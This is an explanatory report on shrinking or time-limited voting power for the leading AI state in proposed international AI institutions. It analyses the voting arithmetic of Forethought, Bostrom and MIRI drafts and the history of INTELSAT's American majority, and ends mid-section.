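# Declining and time-limited voting privileges for a leading AI state

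## What does it mean for a leading state's votes to shrink over time?

Some international organisations give certain members more votes than others. A state that contributes more money or technology tends to ask for more say in return, and the other members may agree in order to have it as a member. With declining or time-limited voting privileges, that state starts with extra votes or a veto (the power to stop a decision alone), and the founding agreement provides for the privilege to shrink or end later, on a set date, by a formula, or when a fixed term expires.

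This idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because one country is ahead. The leading AI state is the one whose developers hold the most capable AI systems and much of the computing power behind them, which in 2026 is the United States. An international institution for advanced AI could do little without that state. Other states have reason to fear an institution that the leader controls permanently, and the leader has reason to refuse one that gives it no more influence than any other member. If its extra voting power shrinks over time, the leader has control at first and other states gain a larger say later.

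The institution could be a joint project, in which several states pay for and run a single effort to build advanced AI, perhaps as far as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do. Members would vote on what to build, when to train the next system, who may use it and how to divide the proceeds. The institution could instead be a licensing body, whose members would vote on who may train or release systems above a certain level of ability, and on what conditions, or on a ceiling for everyone. In a joint project, the leader's extra votes are a return on what it contributes, like a large shareholder's. In a licensing body, they mainly protect the leader's own companies, which have the most to lose from strict licences.

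### The position in late 2026

Neither kind of institution exists, so the evidence on how shrinking votes would work comes from treaty texts, older organisations whose members made similar promises, bargaining theory and draft proposals. Treaty texts can show what the rules were, and historical cases can show what members did with them, but neither can establish that governments would behave the same way over AI.

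The size of the United States' lead is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks it has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China's effort to build its own chips was "probably many years behind" in an interview Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending his government's export controls at the time, so his estimate is hardly neutral.

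The US and Chinese governments do talk about AI. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a regular exchange, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. According to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網), Bessent and the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired a first round in September, and the two sides set the next for 27 November. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, also agreed that a human must take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this agreement appears in no written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to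 keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

None of this, including a hotline, comes close to an institution with votes. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reported that Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. For now, the US and China are not holding the kind of negotiations in which shrinking votes could be proposed.

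### Weighted votes and blocking shares

Weighted voting is a rule that gives members different numbers of votes, usually by investment, use or economic size. It is a minority practice. About 20% of intergovernmental organisations used it in the period after the Second World War, against 45% that decided by majority and 35% that required unanimity, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). (The overview is a survey of the scholarship by a self-declared non-expert, who spent about 20 hours on it and took much of the information from conversations with language models. It is a useful map, and a weak authority on any disputed detail.)

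Voting weights can be based on many different things. Organisations that manage trade in a commodity base them on exports and imports. ITER, the international project to develop fusion power, bases them on contributions, which gives the European Union about 45% of the votes and each of the other members, including the United States and China, about 10%. The members of the Council of the EU simply negotiated their weights under the Treaty of Nice. Many organisations with weighted voting also distribute some votes equally, as "basic votes". In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, these make up about 5% of the total.

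Weighted voting makes it easier to bring powerful states in, but it leaves weaker members more exposed to decisions that harm them. Forethought tentatively suggests that the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining of the deep ocean floor, lost the United States as a member because its members would not accept weighted voting in 1994.

How much power a share of the votes gives a state depends on the share needed to pass a decision. Many organisations require a supermajority (a set share above half, such as two-thirds or 85%) for their more important decisions. The law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, whose work Forethought summarises, say that a higher threshold makes decisions slower and harder to reach but reduces the number of states that the rest can outvote.

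A high threshold has a further effect, which is to hand a veto to any member with enough votes. Call the required share *q* and one member's share *s*. If that member votes no, the most that everyone else can gather is 1 − *s*. The decision fails whenever 1 − *s* is smaller than *q*, which is the same as saying:

*s* > 1 − *q*

A blocking share is a share of votes large enough to stop a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, it is anything above 33.3%. Under an 85% rule, such as the IMF's rule for changing quotas, it is anything above 15%. The United States is the only country with that large a share of IMF votes, so it is the only one that can block quota changes by itself. Smaller members can also block decisions if they vote together. For example, three states with 12% each can block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority.

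The formula applies when the required majority is a share of all votes in the organisation. If it is a share of the votes cast, absences make it easier for a member to block a decision. A member with 30% of all votes cannot block a two-thirds decision when every member votes. But if states holding 15% stay away, that member has 30 of the 85 votes cast, or 35.3%, which is enough to block the decision.

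A state can also have a veto written into the rules, regardless of its share of the votes. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has one of the 15 votes, but any of them can defeat a substantive resolution.

### Stopping a decision and forcing one through

A member can pass a decision alone only if its share *s* is at least the required share *q*. This is much harder than blocking. A permanent member of the Security Council can block a resolution with its own vote, but to pass one it needs eight other votes and no veto from the other four permanent members. In the early years of INTELSAT, the international satellite organisation, important decisions needed the American votes plus at least another 8.5% to 12.5%, so the United States could block such a decision but could not pass one alone.

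Under a simple majority rule, a member with more than half the votes can both pass and defeat any motion. Under a supermajority rule, there is a wide range of vote shares at which a member can block any motion but can't pass one alone. The table shows what a single member can do at various shares if all the other members vote the other way.

| Share of votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds rule | 85% rule |
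|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Passes and blocks | Passes and blocks | Blocks only |
| 52% | Passes and blocks | Blocks only | Blocks only |
| 40% | Neither | Blocks only | Blocks only |
| 30% | Neither | Neither | Blocks only |
| 14% | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The 52% row matches one proposal for a joint project, which would give the United States that share of the votes. The United States could win any ordinary vote alone, but where two-thirds was required, it could only block measures, not pass them alone.

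Reading down a column shows what happens as a leader's share falls. Under any supermajority rule, the leader loses the power to pass decisions alone before it loses the power to block them, often long before. The gap between the two points is 2*q* − 1, or about 33 percentage points under a two-thirds rule and 70 under an 85% rule. If the leader gave up three points a year, it would take about 11 years to cross that gap under the first rule and 23 under the second. During those years, the other members could truthfully say that the leader no longer ran the institution, but the leader could still block any decision it disliked. The veto disappears all at once when the leader's share crosses the blocking threshold, and the other members can then outvote the leader if they all agree.

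Ending a leading state's formal veto may change nothing if its share of the votes stays the same. When decisions require a two-thirds majority, a state with 40% of the votes can still block them after its formal veto expires.

The value of a veto also depends on what happens when the institution makes no decision. If a licensing body forbids anyone to train a large AI system without its permission, a blocking share of the votes lets the leader stop its rivals' projects, and lets a group of rivals stop the leader's. If everyone may build freely until the body votes for a limit, a blocking share lets the leader protect its companies from any limit. A leader that wants to keep building could then give up every other privilege and still get what it wanted. In a joint project, a veto over the release of a finished system can hold up that release, while a veto over the yearly budget can shut down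 the whole project.

### Ways to make the votes fall, and what happens if nobody acts

Every scheme for reducing votes needs a trigger, which is the date, event or measurement that starts the reduction. It also needs a default rule, which applies if the members fail to agree on the next arrangement by the deadline. The default deserves at least as much attention as the trigger, because a member that benefits from it can let the deadline pass instead of persuading the others.

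The simplest design is a fixed schedule. The founding treaty might give the leader 60% of the votes for five years, 45% for the next five and 30% after that. These reductions are automatic, so a leader that changes its mind must persuade the other states to amend the treaty, and delay benefits the others. However, the leader's share falls on the scheduled dates whether or not its technical lead has shrunk.

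Under a formula, the organisation calculates each member's votes from something it measures, such as money invested, use of the service or the size of the economy. The best-known example is the IMF's. It calculates a figure for each member's quota, which sets what the member pays and most of its votes, from four quantities: gross domestic product (60% of it at market exchange rates and 40% adjusted for local prices), openness to trade and payments, the variability of receipts and capital flows, and reserves. It then slightly narrows the gaps between members' results. An AI institution might measure spending on the project, computing power, or capability diffusion (the spread of frontier AI abilities from the leader to other states).

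If a formula sets the votes and the organisation must apply each new calculation automatically, votes change without anyone acting. If the calculation is only a starting point for negotiation, as in the IMF, where any change to quotas needs 85% of the votes, the old shares stay until a supermajority agrees to change them. A formula can also increase the leader's share if the leader invests faster than its partners, and under an automatic formula the others would have no default to protect them from that increase.

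Dilution reduces a leading state's share of the votes without a set schedule. The leader keeps the votes it has, but its share falls as others join or invest more. If a leader holds 60 of 100 votes and newcomers bring 50 more, its share drops to 40%. Newcomers would have to bring more than 80 votes to push it below one-third. If nobody joins, its share stays the same, so the admission rule is decisive. ITER admits new members only by unanimity, according to Forethought. A leader with that veto would be diluted only if it agreed to admit new members, so the others would have to rely on its willingness to do so.

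A periodic review requires the members to meet at intervals, such as every five years, and consider whether the voting shares still make sense. This obligation is weak because the existing shares normally continue if the members fail to agree, and a leader with enough votes to block changes can prevent agreement. Delay serves the leader more plainly under this design than under any other. The members' agreement can reverse that by including a sunset clause, which ends a power or an agreement at a set time unless the members renew it. For example, the leader's extra votes could lapse unless the review renews them.

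The last design is a fixed term followed by renegotiation. The members sign interim arrangements quickly, with the leader in a strong position, and undertake to replace them with definitive arrangements, the lasting ones, by a certain date. Three quite different defaults can hide behind the same undertaking:

- The interim terms continue until the members agree on something else. The leader keeps its privileges and has little reason to hurry.
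- The privileges end and the institution carries on under terms that the treaty set out in advance, such as equal votes. The other members can afford to wait, and the leader has to bargain.
- The whole agreement ends. Delay then favours whoever needs the institution least. If the leader could carry on with its own laboratories while its partners lost their access, that would be the leader, even though on paper its privileges had run out.

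The agreement also has to set the voting thresholds. Suppose a leader's share is due to fall from 22% to 18% in an institution that requires an 80% majority for important decisions. Blocking a decision takes more than 20% of the votes, so the leader would lose its veto. But if the members raise the threshold to 85% in the same package, any share above 15% is enough to block, and the leader keeps its veto.

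## What do current proposals for joint AI projects say about the leader's votes?

Researchers published at least three detailed plans for governing advanced AI internationally in 2025 and 2026, and none contains a timetable or formula for reducing the leading state's votes. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closest. It would give the United States 52% of the votes in a joint project and set a deadline for negotiating a replacement agreement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's plan would give votes to whoever buys shares in an AI company. A plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, would give the United States and China each a veto with no end date. All three are drafts, and no government has adopted any of them.

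### A majority for the United States

The research organisation Forethought modelled its plan for a joint AI project on INTELSAT, which it discusses in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with one another, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other states, including China, could join later by buying a share in the project's ownership. Forethought does not propose China as a founder because it presumes that the United States would refuse to accept China in that role.

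Votes and profits would follow equity, and founders would pay in proportion to what they hold.

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| States in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23% | Only if the buyer is a state |

A state in good standing is a non-member that has verifiably not tried to train very large AI models without the project's permission and has not attacked a member. Half of the 10% would go to these states in equal shares, and the other half in proportion to their populations.

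Under the plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or defeat them alone. The plan aims to let the US "call the shots day to day" while giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions. According to Forethought, this makes the plan more feasible and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

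Those few decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include which company builds AGI, what limits to place on its goals and values, and when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are enough to run it). They also include admission disputes, whether a non-member is in good standing, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty.

Members would need the project's approval to train a model of their own using more than 10²⁷ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations), and the project could change that limit. The list of major decisions includes neither granting approval nor changing the limit, though both are important. Forethought may not have meant the list to be complete, but if the ordinary voting rule applies, the United States alone could decide whether a British or American laboratory may train a large model.

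### How far the American share could fall

Forethought gives the equity shares without working through what they mean for votes. The calculations here are arithmetic from its figures.

If states buy all of the 23%, and the 10% carries votes too, the United States has 52% of the votes. It needs another 14.7 points to reach the two-thirds required for a major decision. The other eight founders hold 15 points between them, so the nine founders together have 67%, a third of a point more than required. If one founder with an average holding (about 1.9 points) votes no, the United States needs support from later members. The other members together have 48%, so they cannot pass anything against it.

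The other members could block the United States only with a very broad alliance. They would need more than 33.3 points, or about 70% of all non-American votes. The later buyers and the states in good standing hold 33 points between them, so they would still need at least one founder. Even if China bought the entire 23%, it would not have a veto.

Companies may buy equity and take profits, but they get no votes. If the project counts only the equity that carries votes, each point a company buys raises the American share of the vote. If companies held all of the 23%, only 77 points would carry votes, and the United States would have 52 of them, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds test alone. Companies would need to hold at least 22 of the 23 points for this to happen, which seems unlikely if many states want to join.

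The United States is much more likely to hold two-thirds of the votes if the 10% share for non-member states in good standing carries no votes. Forethought ties votes to equity and denies them to companies and individuals, which suggests that these states would vote. But its draft treaty lists "influence over the decisions" as a benefit of membership, and it gives these states a fraction of the profits without mentioning votes. If they have none, the United States would hold two-thirds of the votes once companies held 12% of the equity.

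| Who holds the 23% | US share if the 10% votes | US share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| States hold all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| States and companies hold half each | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies hold all of it | 67.5% | 77.6% |

The project could instead measure the two-thirds against all equity, whether or not it carries votes. A major decision would then always need 66.7 of the 100 points. If companies held the 23%, only 77 points would carry votes, and any group of states with more than 10.3 points could block a decision. Selling that equity to companies would therefore give the United States full control if only voting equity counts, but would make it easier for other states to block the United States if all equity counts. The draft does not specify which method applies.

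The bottom row also describes the project's first days, when nobody would own any of the 23% because Forethought would sell it in stages to pay for successive training runs. If unsold equity has no votes, the United States would begin with 67.5% of the vote if the 10% carries votes, or 77.6% if it does not. Its share would fall as states bought in. The United States could no longer pass major decisions alone once they had bought more than one percentage point of the equity in the first case, or more than 11 in the second.

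This dilutes the United States' share, but only to 52%, because only 23 points are for sale and the draft has no rule for issuing more. Changing the shares would presumably take an amendment, which the United States could block, so it would keep both its veto and its control of ordinary business. That might change if a member failed to pay. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the draft treaty has no rule for missed payments.

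### Checks that do not depend on equity

In Forethought's summary of the plan, major decisions require the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty at the end of the same document includes only the vote requirement. Forethought does not explain the difference, which may be an oversight.

The other founders would have much less power under the draft treaty than under the summary's rule. The summary's rule requires two-thirds of the nine founders to agree, so the United States would need five others for any major decision, however large its share of the votes. Any four founders could block a decision, even though four with average holdings have only 7.5% of the equity. Under the draft treaty, those four would have little power. If companies bought enough of the equity, and the project counted only shares with votes, the United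 States could pass every major decision alone, including amendments. It could then rewrite the voting rules, cancel the deadline for a new agreement or declare a troublesome country to be no longer in good standing.

Both the summary and the draft treaty put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Only the summary gives the leaders of all the founding members access to shut-off switches for the data centres. Forethought wants the switches in case the United States takes over the data centres after AGI arrives. Forethought doesn't specify whether one government could use a switch alone or several would have to act together.

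Similarly, if the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, an annotated version of the plan, suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. It hides the decryption key in a random curve, here a polynomial of degree five, and gives each founder one point on the curve. Any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve and find the key, but with only five, every possible key remains equally likely.

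These safeguards give the United States the same weight as New Zealand. In the simplest version of the scheme, six other founders could unlock the model without American consent, though doing so would break the project's voting rules. If the safeguards worked, they would limit the power of the American majority from the first day, without any later reduction in votes. However, Forethought thinks the United States might plausibly refuse the shut-off switches. It offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed part of the project's chips and can destroy only those chips if it thinks others are breaking the agreement.

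### Five years after AGI, or 2045

Forethought's draft treaty creates an interim arrangement, and its members must make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This requirement is the only part of the plan that might end the American majority.

If AGI arrived in 2030, the deadline would be 2035. If it arrived in 2040 or later, or never, the deadline would be 2045. The 2045 backstop is useful because it limits what the leader could gain from a dispute over whether AGI exists. If AGI arrived in 2030 and the leader prevented anyone from certifying it, the leader could delay the deadline by at most ten years.

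Forethought's definition of AGI adds to the usual one the requirement that the AI work more cheaply than the relevant people at any level of expertise. Forethought acknowledges that this is a much higher bar than some others use. A government that wanted more time could argue that AGI had not arrived by pointing to a trade in which people still had jobs, or to a task that machines could do only at a higher price.

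An expert committee would decide, "if necessary", when AI had crossed the threshold. The draft does not say who appoints the committee. Since the appointment is not on the list of major decisions, it may be an ordinary one, and the United States could then choose the people who decide when the time limit on its own privileges starts. Making the appointment a major decision would not help much, because the United States could veto every candidate, and without a committee there might be no certificate until 2045. To keep the United States from controlling when the time limit starts, the treaty would have to name the committee members itself or let an outside body choose them.

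The draft also does not say what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continue, the United States keeps its majority. If the agreement lapses, the members have to settle who may use the models, which the project owns, while half of the computers are in the United States. The successor agreement would probably need a two-thirds vote, as an amendment would, and the United States could then block every version. The draft does not require the successor to give the United States fewer votes. The deadline therefore obliges the United States to negotiate, but the outcome depends on bargaining power at the time.

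Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that designing a good government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it better later, with more thought and help from AI. It recommends a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as INTELSAT's members had. Until then, it prefers fixed, weighted votes. Under one person, one vote, a country could seize power by multiplying its people, because AGI could allow very fast population growth through digital citizens or artificial wombs. Under one country, one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

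This is a decent argument against tying votes to population, but a weaker one against a fixed schedule of reductions, which no country could manipulate by growing. Forethought also concedes that fixed weights could become very disproportionate over time.

The same companion note gives the best reason to worry about the five-year period. If AI systems begin to improve AI very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), the first project to build AGI could soon become powerful enough to dominate every other country, making it a world government in practice. Forethought considers this plausible but uncertain, and also allows for slower progress in which competitors catch up. In that case, five more years of an American majority might do little lasting harm. But in an intelligence explosion, the members would make their most important decisions under the interim rules, and there might be little left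 to negotiate over by the time of the renegotiation.

Another note in Forethought's series proposes holding the negotiation earlier. When AI crossed defined capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene other countries to draft treaties. Crossing the thresholds would trigger these talks but not a change in votes.

Forethought expects many of the plan's specifics to be wrong and does not plan to continue the research. The plan's author has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because an intelligence explosion now seems more likely to be muted.

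### Votes that anyone can buy

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes sharing control without giving countries fixed votes. One or more companies would build AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world would buy their shares. Foreign rivals could invest too, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% for any one country. The leading state's influence over the companies would fall as foreigners bought shares and rise if Americans bought them back, without the need for a treaty.

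However, a country's share of the votes could be much smaller than its share of the company. Bostrom describes three possible classes of share, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first kind, while the other two might go only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. Some of the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties. His numbers are only illustrations, and he would ideally like votes as well as profits to be widely spread. But if 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. A country that bought 20% of the company in ordinary shares would have under 2%. (These percentages are calculated from the example, not taken from Bostrom.) Foreign ownership could grow for years under such a structure without foreign investors being able to outvote the founders.

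The US government might own no shares. As host, it could still pass laws to stop the company from deploying a model it considered unsafe, shut down the development of more advanced models, or insist on vetting staff. This arrangement may be better for the leading state, because it keeps a kind of veto that comes from its jurisdiction over the company and that other shareholders cannot dilute.

Bostrom would instead have the government give up some powers at the outset. It would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. He suggests backing these promises with laws and treaties, data centres in several countries, and technical controls. In one such control, each of *M* countries holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends signed messages to data centres in the United States, which keep running as long as at least *N*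 messages arrive. To stop them, *M* − *N* + 1 countries have to withhold their messages, which means six countries if there are nine in total and *N* is four.

Forethought's plan for divided model weights also involves six countries out of nine, but six founders must agree before anyone can decrypt the model, so four can prevent its use by doing nothing. Under Bostrom's scheme with these numbers, the machines keep running unless six countries act to stop them. The leader would much prefer Bostrom's arrangement, and its partners Forethought's.

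Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), after which he expects governance to need fundamental changes. He doesn't say when those changes would happen, what would trigger them or what rules would follow. He notes that American dominance of INTELSAT gradually gave way to more power for other countries, but he includes no similar transition in his own plan. He calls the model "basically the status quo", or more precisely something that the status quo approximates, and offers it as an option to compare with others, without much conviction that it is right.

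### Two vetoes with no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI team's plan, would stop countries from building superintelligence rather than help them build AGI together. It resembles a licensing body with very strict limits. Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse.

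The United States and China would also be the first members of an Executive Council, which sets policy and the budget and oversees a technical body. The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties to the treaty can make recommendations and may be invited to the Council's discussions, but they have no vote.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council's members would be the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately". New members could join later, but since the Council decides by consensus, either country could probably keep everyone else out. In a body with weighted votes, new members would dilute the founders' voting power. Under consensus, each would instead get its own veto, which would make decisions harder to pass but leave the American and Chinese vetoes as strong as before.

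An earlier draft treaty gave the leading state much less voting power. Its *Article III*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, by two of the institute's leaders, creates a council with 15 seats. Five are reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten rotate among elected states. Each member has one vote, and the draft mentions no veto. Most decisions need a simple majority. Appointing the head of the agency takes two-thirds, but the five permanent members could not block even this appointment on their own, because the other ten votes are exactly two-thirds of 15. The later version replaced the leader's equal vote with a veto. Scher and colleagues defend the two-country Council because it reflects geopolitical realities and is more flexible, since fewer parties have to agree to any change.

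The proposed agreement is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. The suggested conditions for lifting its restrictions include a long record of success in making AI systems safe and strong controls on misuse, but none concerns the Council's voting rules. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but only the Council can amend the agreement, again by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto any reduction in their own privileges.

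The draft includes time limits elsewhere. The head of the technical body serves a four-year term and can serve a second. In an emergency, that official can change the limits on training immediately, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The two leading states' vetoes have no comparable sunset clause.

The treaty bans the largest training runs from the start, so an American veto could keep the ban in place or stop the technical body from tightening it, but could not lift it for American companies. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States could therefore keep its special position after losing the lead that justified it. In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for the agreement did not exist.

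A party that no longer accepts these terms can leave on 12 months' notice, according to MIRI. During that year, the Council and the technical body may take steps to ensure that the departing state cannot go on to build superintelligence, and the state must cooperate. If the United States or China were leaving and kept its Council seat until the year ended, it could veto those steps.

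## How did the United States lose its voting majority in INTELSAT?

INTELSAT built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. When its founding agreement opened for signature in August 1964, the United States held 61% of the votes. From February 1973 it could cast at most 40%, and INTELSAT recalculated the US share every year based on US use of the satellites. The founding agreement had committed the members to negotiate a permanent agreement later, and the United States lost its majority in that negotiation, not through a timetable set in 1964. Forethought's plan for a joint AI project would also commit its members to negotiate a permanent agreement later.

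### The American majority of 1964

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with a mandate to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The President appointed three of its 15 directors, according to Forethought. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and 15 European states agreed on the interim terms printed in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

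Each government signed the main treaty and either signed a companion agreement itself or named a telecommunications body to sign it. The United States named Comsat, which therefore paid the American contribution and cast the American votes. The main treaty also made Comsat the manager of the system.

A signatory's votes equalled its quota, which was its percentage of the cost of designing and building the satellites. The negotiators based the quotas on how much they expected each country to use the system. They relied mainly on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic for 1968, according to *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967), a later US proposal for permanent terms. Forethought adds that the forecasts included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, which raised the American figure.

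Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but the list of quotas printed by Her Majesty's Stationery Office gives 61.0%. Its 19 quotas add up to exactly 100 with the higher figure, so Forethought has probably swapped two digits.

The United States was sure of keeping its majority if its starting quota was 61%, but not if it was 60.1%. As new members joined, everyone's quota shrank in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17% in total, so the founders would keep at least 83% of their original shares. For the United States, that minimum is 50.6% if it started with 61%, and 49.9% if it started with 60.1%. Forethought gives a minimum of 50.5%, which fits the higher starting figure much better.

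| Members | Votes at the start | Votes if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| The 15 European founders | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Newcomers | 0% | 17.0% |

The members had thus agreed to dilute the American share, but only to just above one half. It could fall further only if the United States chose to pay less. The members had estimated the cost at $200 million, and none of them had to contribute to spending above that. If some members declined, others could pay in their place and take over the corresponding part of their quotas. This could also have raised the American share, if Comsat had paid when its partners would not.

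### What the other founders could block

INTELSAT's governing committee tried to act unanimously. When it could not, most decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win them alone as long as enough members attended. But the 1964 agreement listed 14 kinds of decision that needed wider support, including the choice of satellite system, the main budget categories, large contracts, launches, charges to users and Comsat's pay as manager. For these, the supporters' combined votes had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5.

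At the start, this meant 61 plus 12.5, or 73.5 votes out of 100. The other members had only 39 between them, so they could pass nothing on the list without the United States. The United States in turn needed about a third of their votes. If *u* is the largest member's share, the others can outvote it under this rule only when

100 − *u* ≥ *u* + 12.5

which requires *u* to be 43.75 or less. The limit on newcomers' quotas kept the American share well above that level, so the United States had a veto for as long as the interim terms lasted.

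The European founders also had a veto at first if they voted together. Even with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, the United States had 69.5 votes, four short of the number it needed. Forethought reports that the United States had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, which bargained as a bloc.

The three countries' combined quota of 8.5 appears again in the rules for breaking a deadlock. If the committee had not chosen a satellite system for basic global coverage within 60 days, the required margin fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5. The same applied to budgets, contracts and launches for the first phases of the network. With the three countries' votes, the United States could then proceed even if every European member objected. The Europeans could not prevent this by staying away, since a meeting was valid if the members present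 had 8.5 votes more than the largest member.

New members weakened Europe's position further. They reduced the European share along with the American one, but also gave the United States more potential partners. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they and the three non-European partners could together supply the 12.5 votes that the United States needed to get its way against Europe. This calculation is based on the quotas and assumes that each group voted as a bloc.

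The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. The voting thresholds still mattered in those cases, because each side knew what would happen if it insisted on a vote.

### A promise to negotiate, with no penalty for delay

Article IX of the 1964 agreement set out the steps towards a permanent agreement. The committee had to recommend definitive arrangements within a year after the first global system began operating, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The United States then had to convene a conference within three months. The members would "seek to ensure" that the new arrangements took effect as early as practicable, with a target of 1 January 1970.

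The article set few requirements for the content of the new agreement. The agreement had to protect existing investments, be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union (the United Nations agency for telecommunications), and give every party "an opportunity of contributing to the determination of general policy". None of these requirements called for a smaller American share. The committee had to consider in its report whether to make the interim terms permanent, so a conference could have confirmed the American majority without breaking any promise.

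The default rule also helped the United States, because Article XV kept the interim terms, including Comsat's role as manager, in force until the definitive ones replaced them, however long that took.

The members met the deadlines for the report and the conference, but missed the target for the new agreement by just over three years. Forethought gives the sequence:

- The committee submitted its report in December 1968, and the first conference met in Washington from 24 February to 21 March 1969.
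- A preparatory committee met three times that year to reduce the number of competing proposals.
- At a second conference, in February and March 1970, Japan and Australia offered a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft.
- The final conference opened on 14 April 1971 and agreed on the text in May.

According to Forethought, American negotiators in 1964 hoped to prolong the interim period as much as possible so that their country could benefit from its technological monopoly while it lasted. The delay suited that aim, but this does not prove the United States caused it. The members also disagreed about who should manage the system and whether groups of countries could launch their own regional satellites, and dozens of governments had to settle these questions together.

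The case therefore gives only limited support to the idea that a duty to renegotiate is enough. The duty made the members negotiate on time, but the treaty did not oblige the United States to accept fewer votes, so something else must explain why it did. Forethought's explanation is that everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink and Europe's bargaining position to improve. Article XI also let any member leave on three months' notice. Members had no alternative system to join in the early years, but this right would become more useful once the Europeans could build satellites themselves.

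### The bargaining over votes, 1967 to 1971

The United States made its first proposal in October 1967, more than a year before the committee's report was due. *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* proposed that each member's share of the investment should match its actual use of the jointly financed satellites. INTELSAT would adjust the shares every year based on the previous year's use. The paper predicted a substantial gap between the fixed quotas and actual use by 1969, because the forecasts behind the quotas had been incomplete. For instance, they had not properly accounted for television or for places that satellites would connect for the first time.

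Votes in the governing body would be proportional to these shares, but no member could have more than 50%. Every substantive decision would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would give up its guaranteed majority but keep its veto as long as it had more than a third of the votes.

The proposal also protected Comsat's position as manager. The governing body would have to propose any replacement, and an assembly of all members would have to approve it by a majority that included two-thirds of the investment shares. The 50% ceiling applied only to votes in the governing body, so the United States could use its full investment share in the assembly to keep Comsat in place. The American delegation's draft treaty of 21 February 1969, filed with the same paper, kept the 50% ceiling. It gave the manager a fixed-term contract, but INTELSAT could renew it each time it ran out.

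Much of the argument at the 1969 conference was about what should count as use. Canada's delegation objected to counting domestic traffic, recalling that if the negotiators had counted it in 1964, the United States and Canada would together have been entitled to about 99% of the investment. Switzerland's delegation wanted to count only international traffic and also to give every member an equal basic share. Kuwait's delegation proposed dividing 40% of the shares equally among the members and the rest by use.

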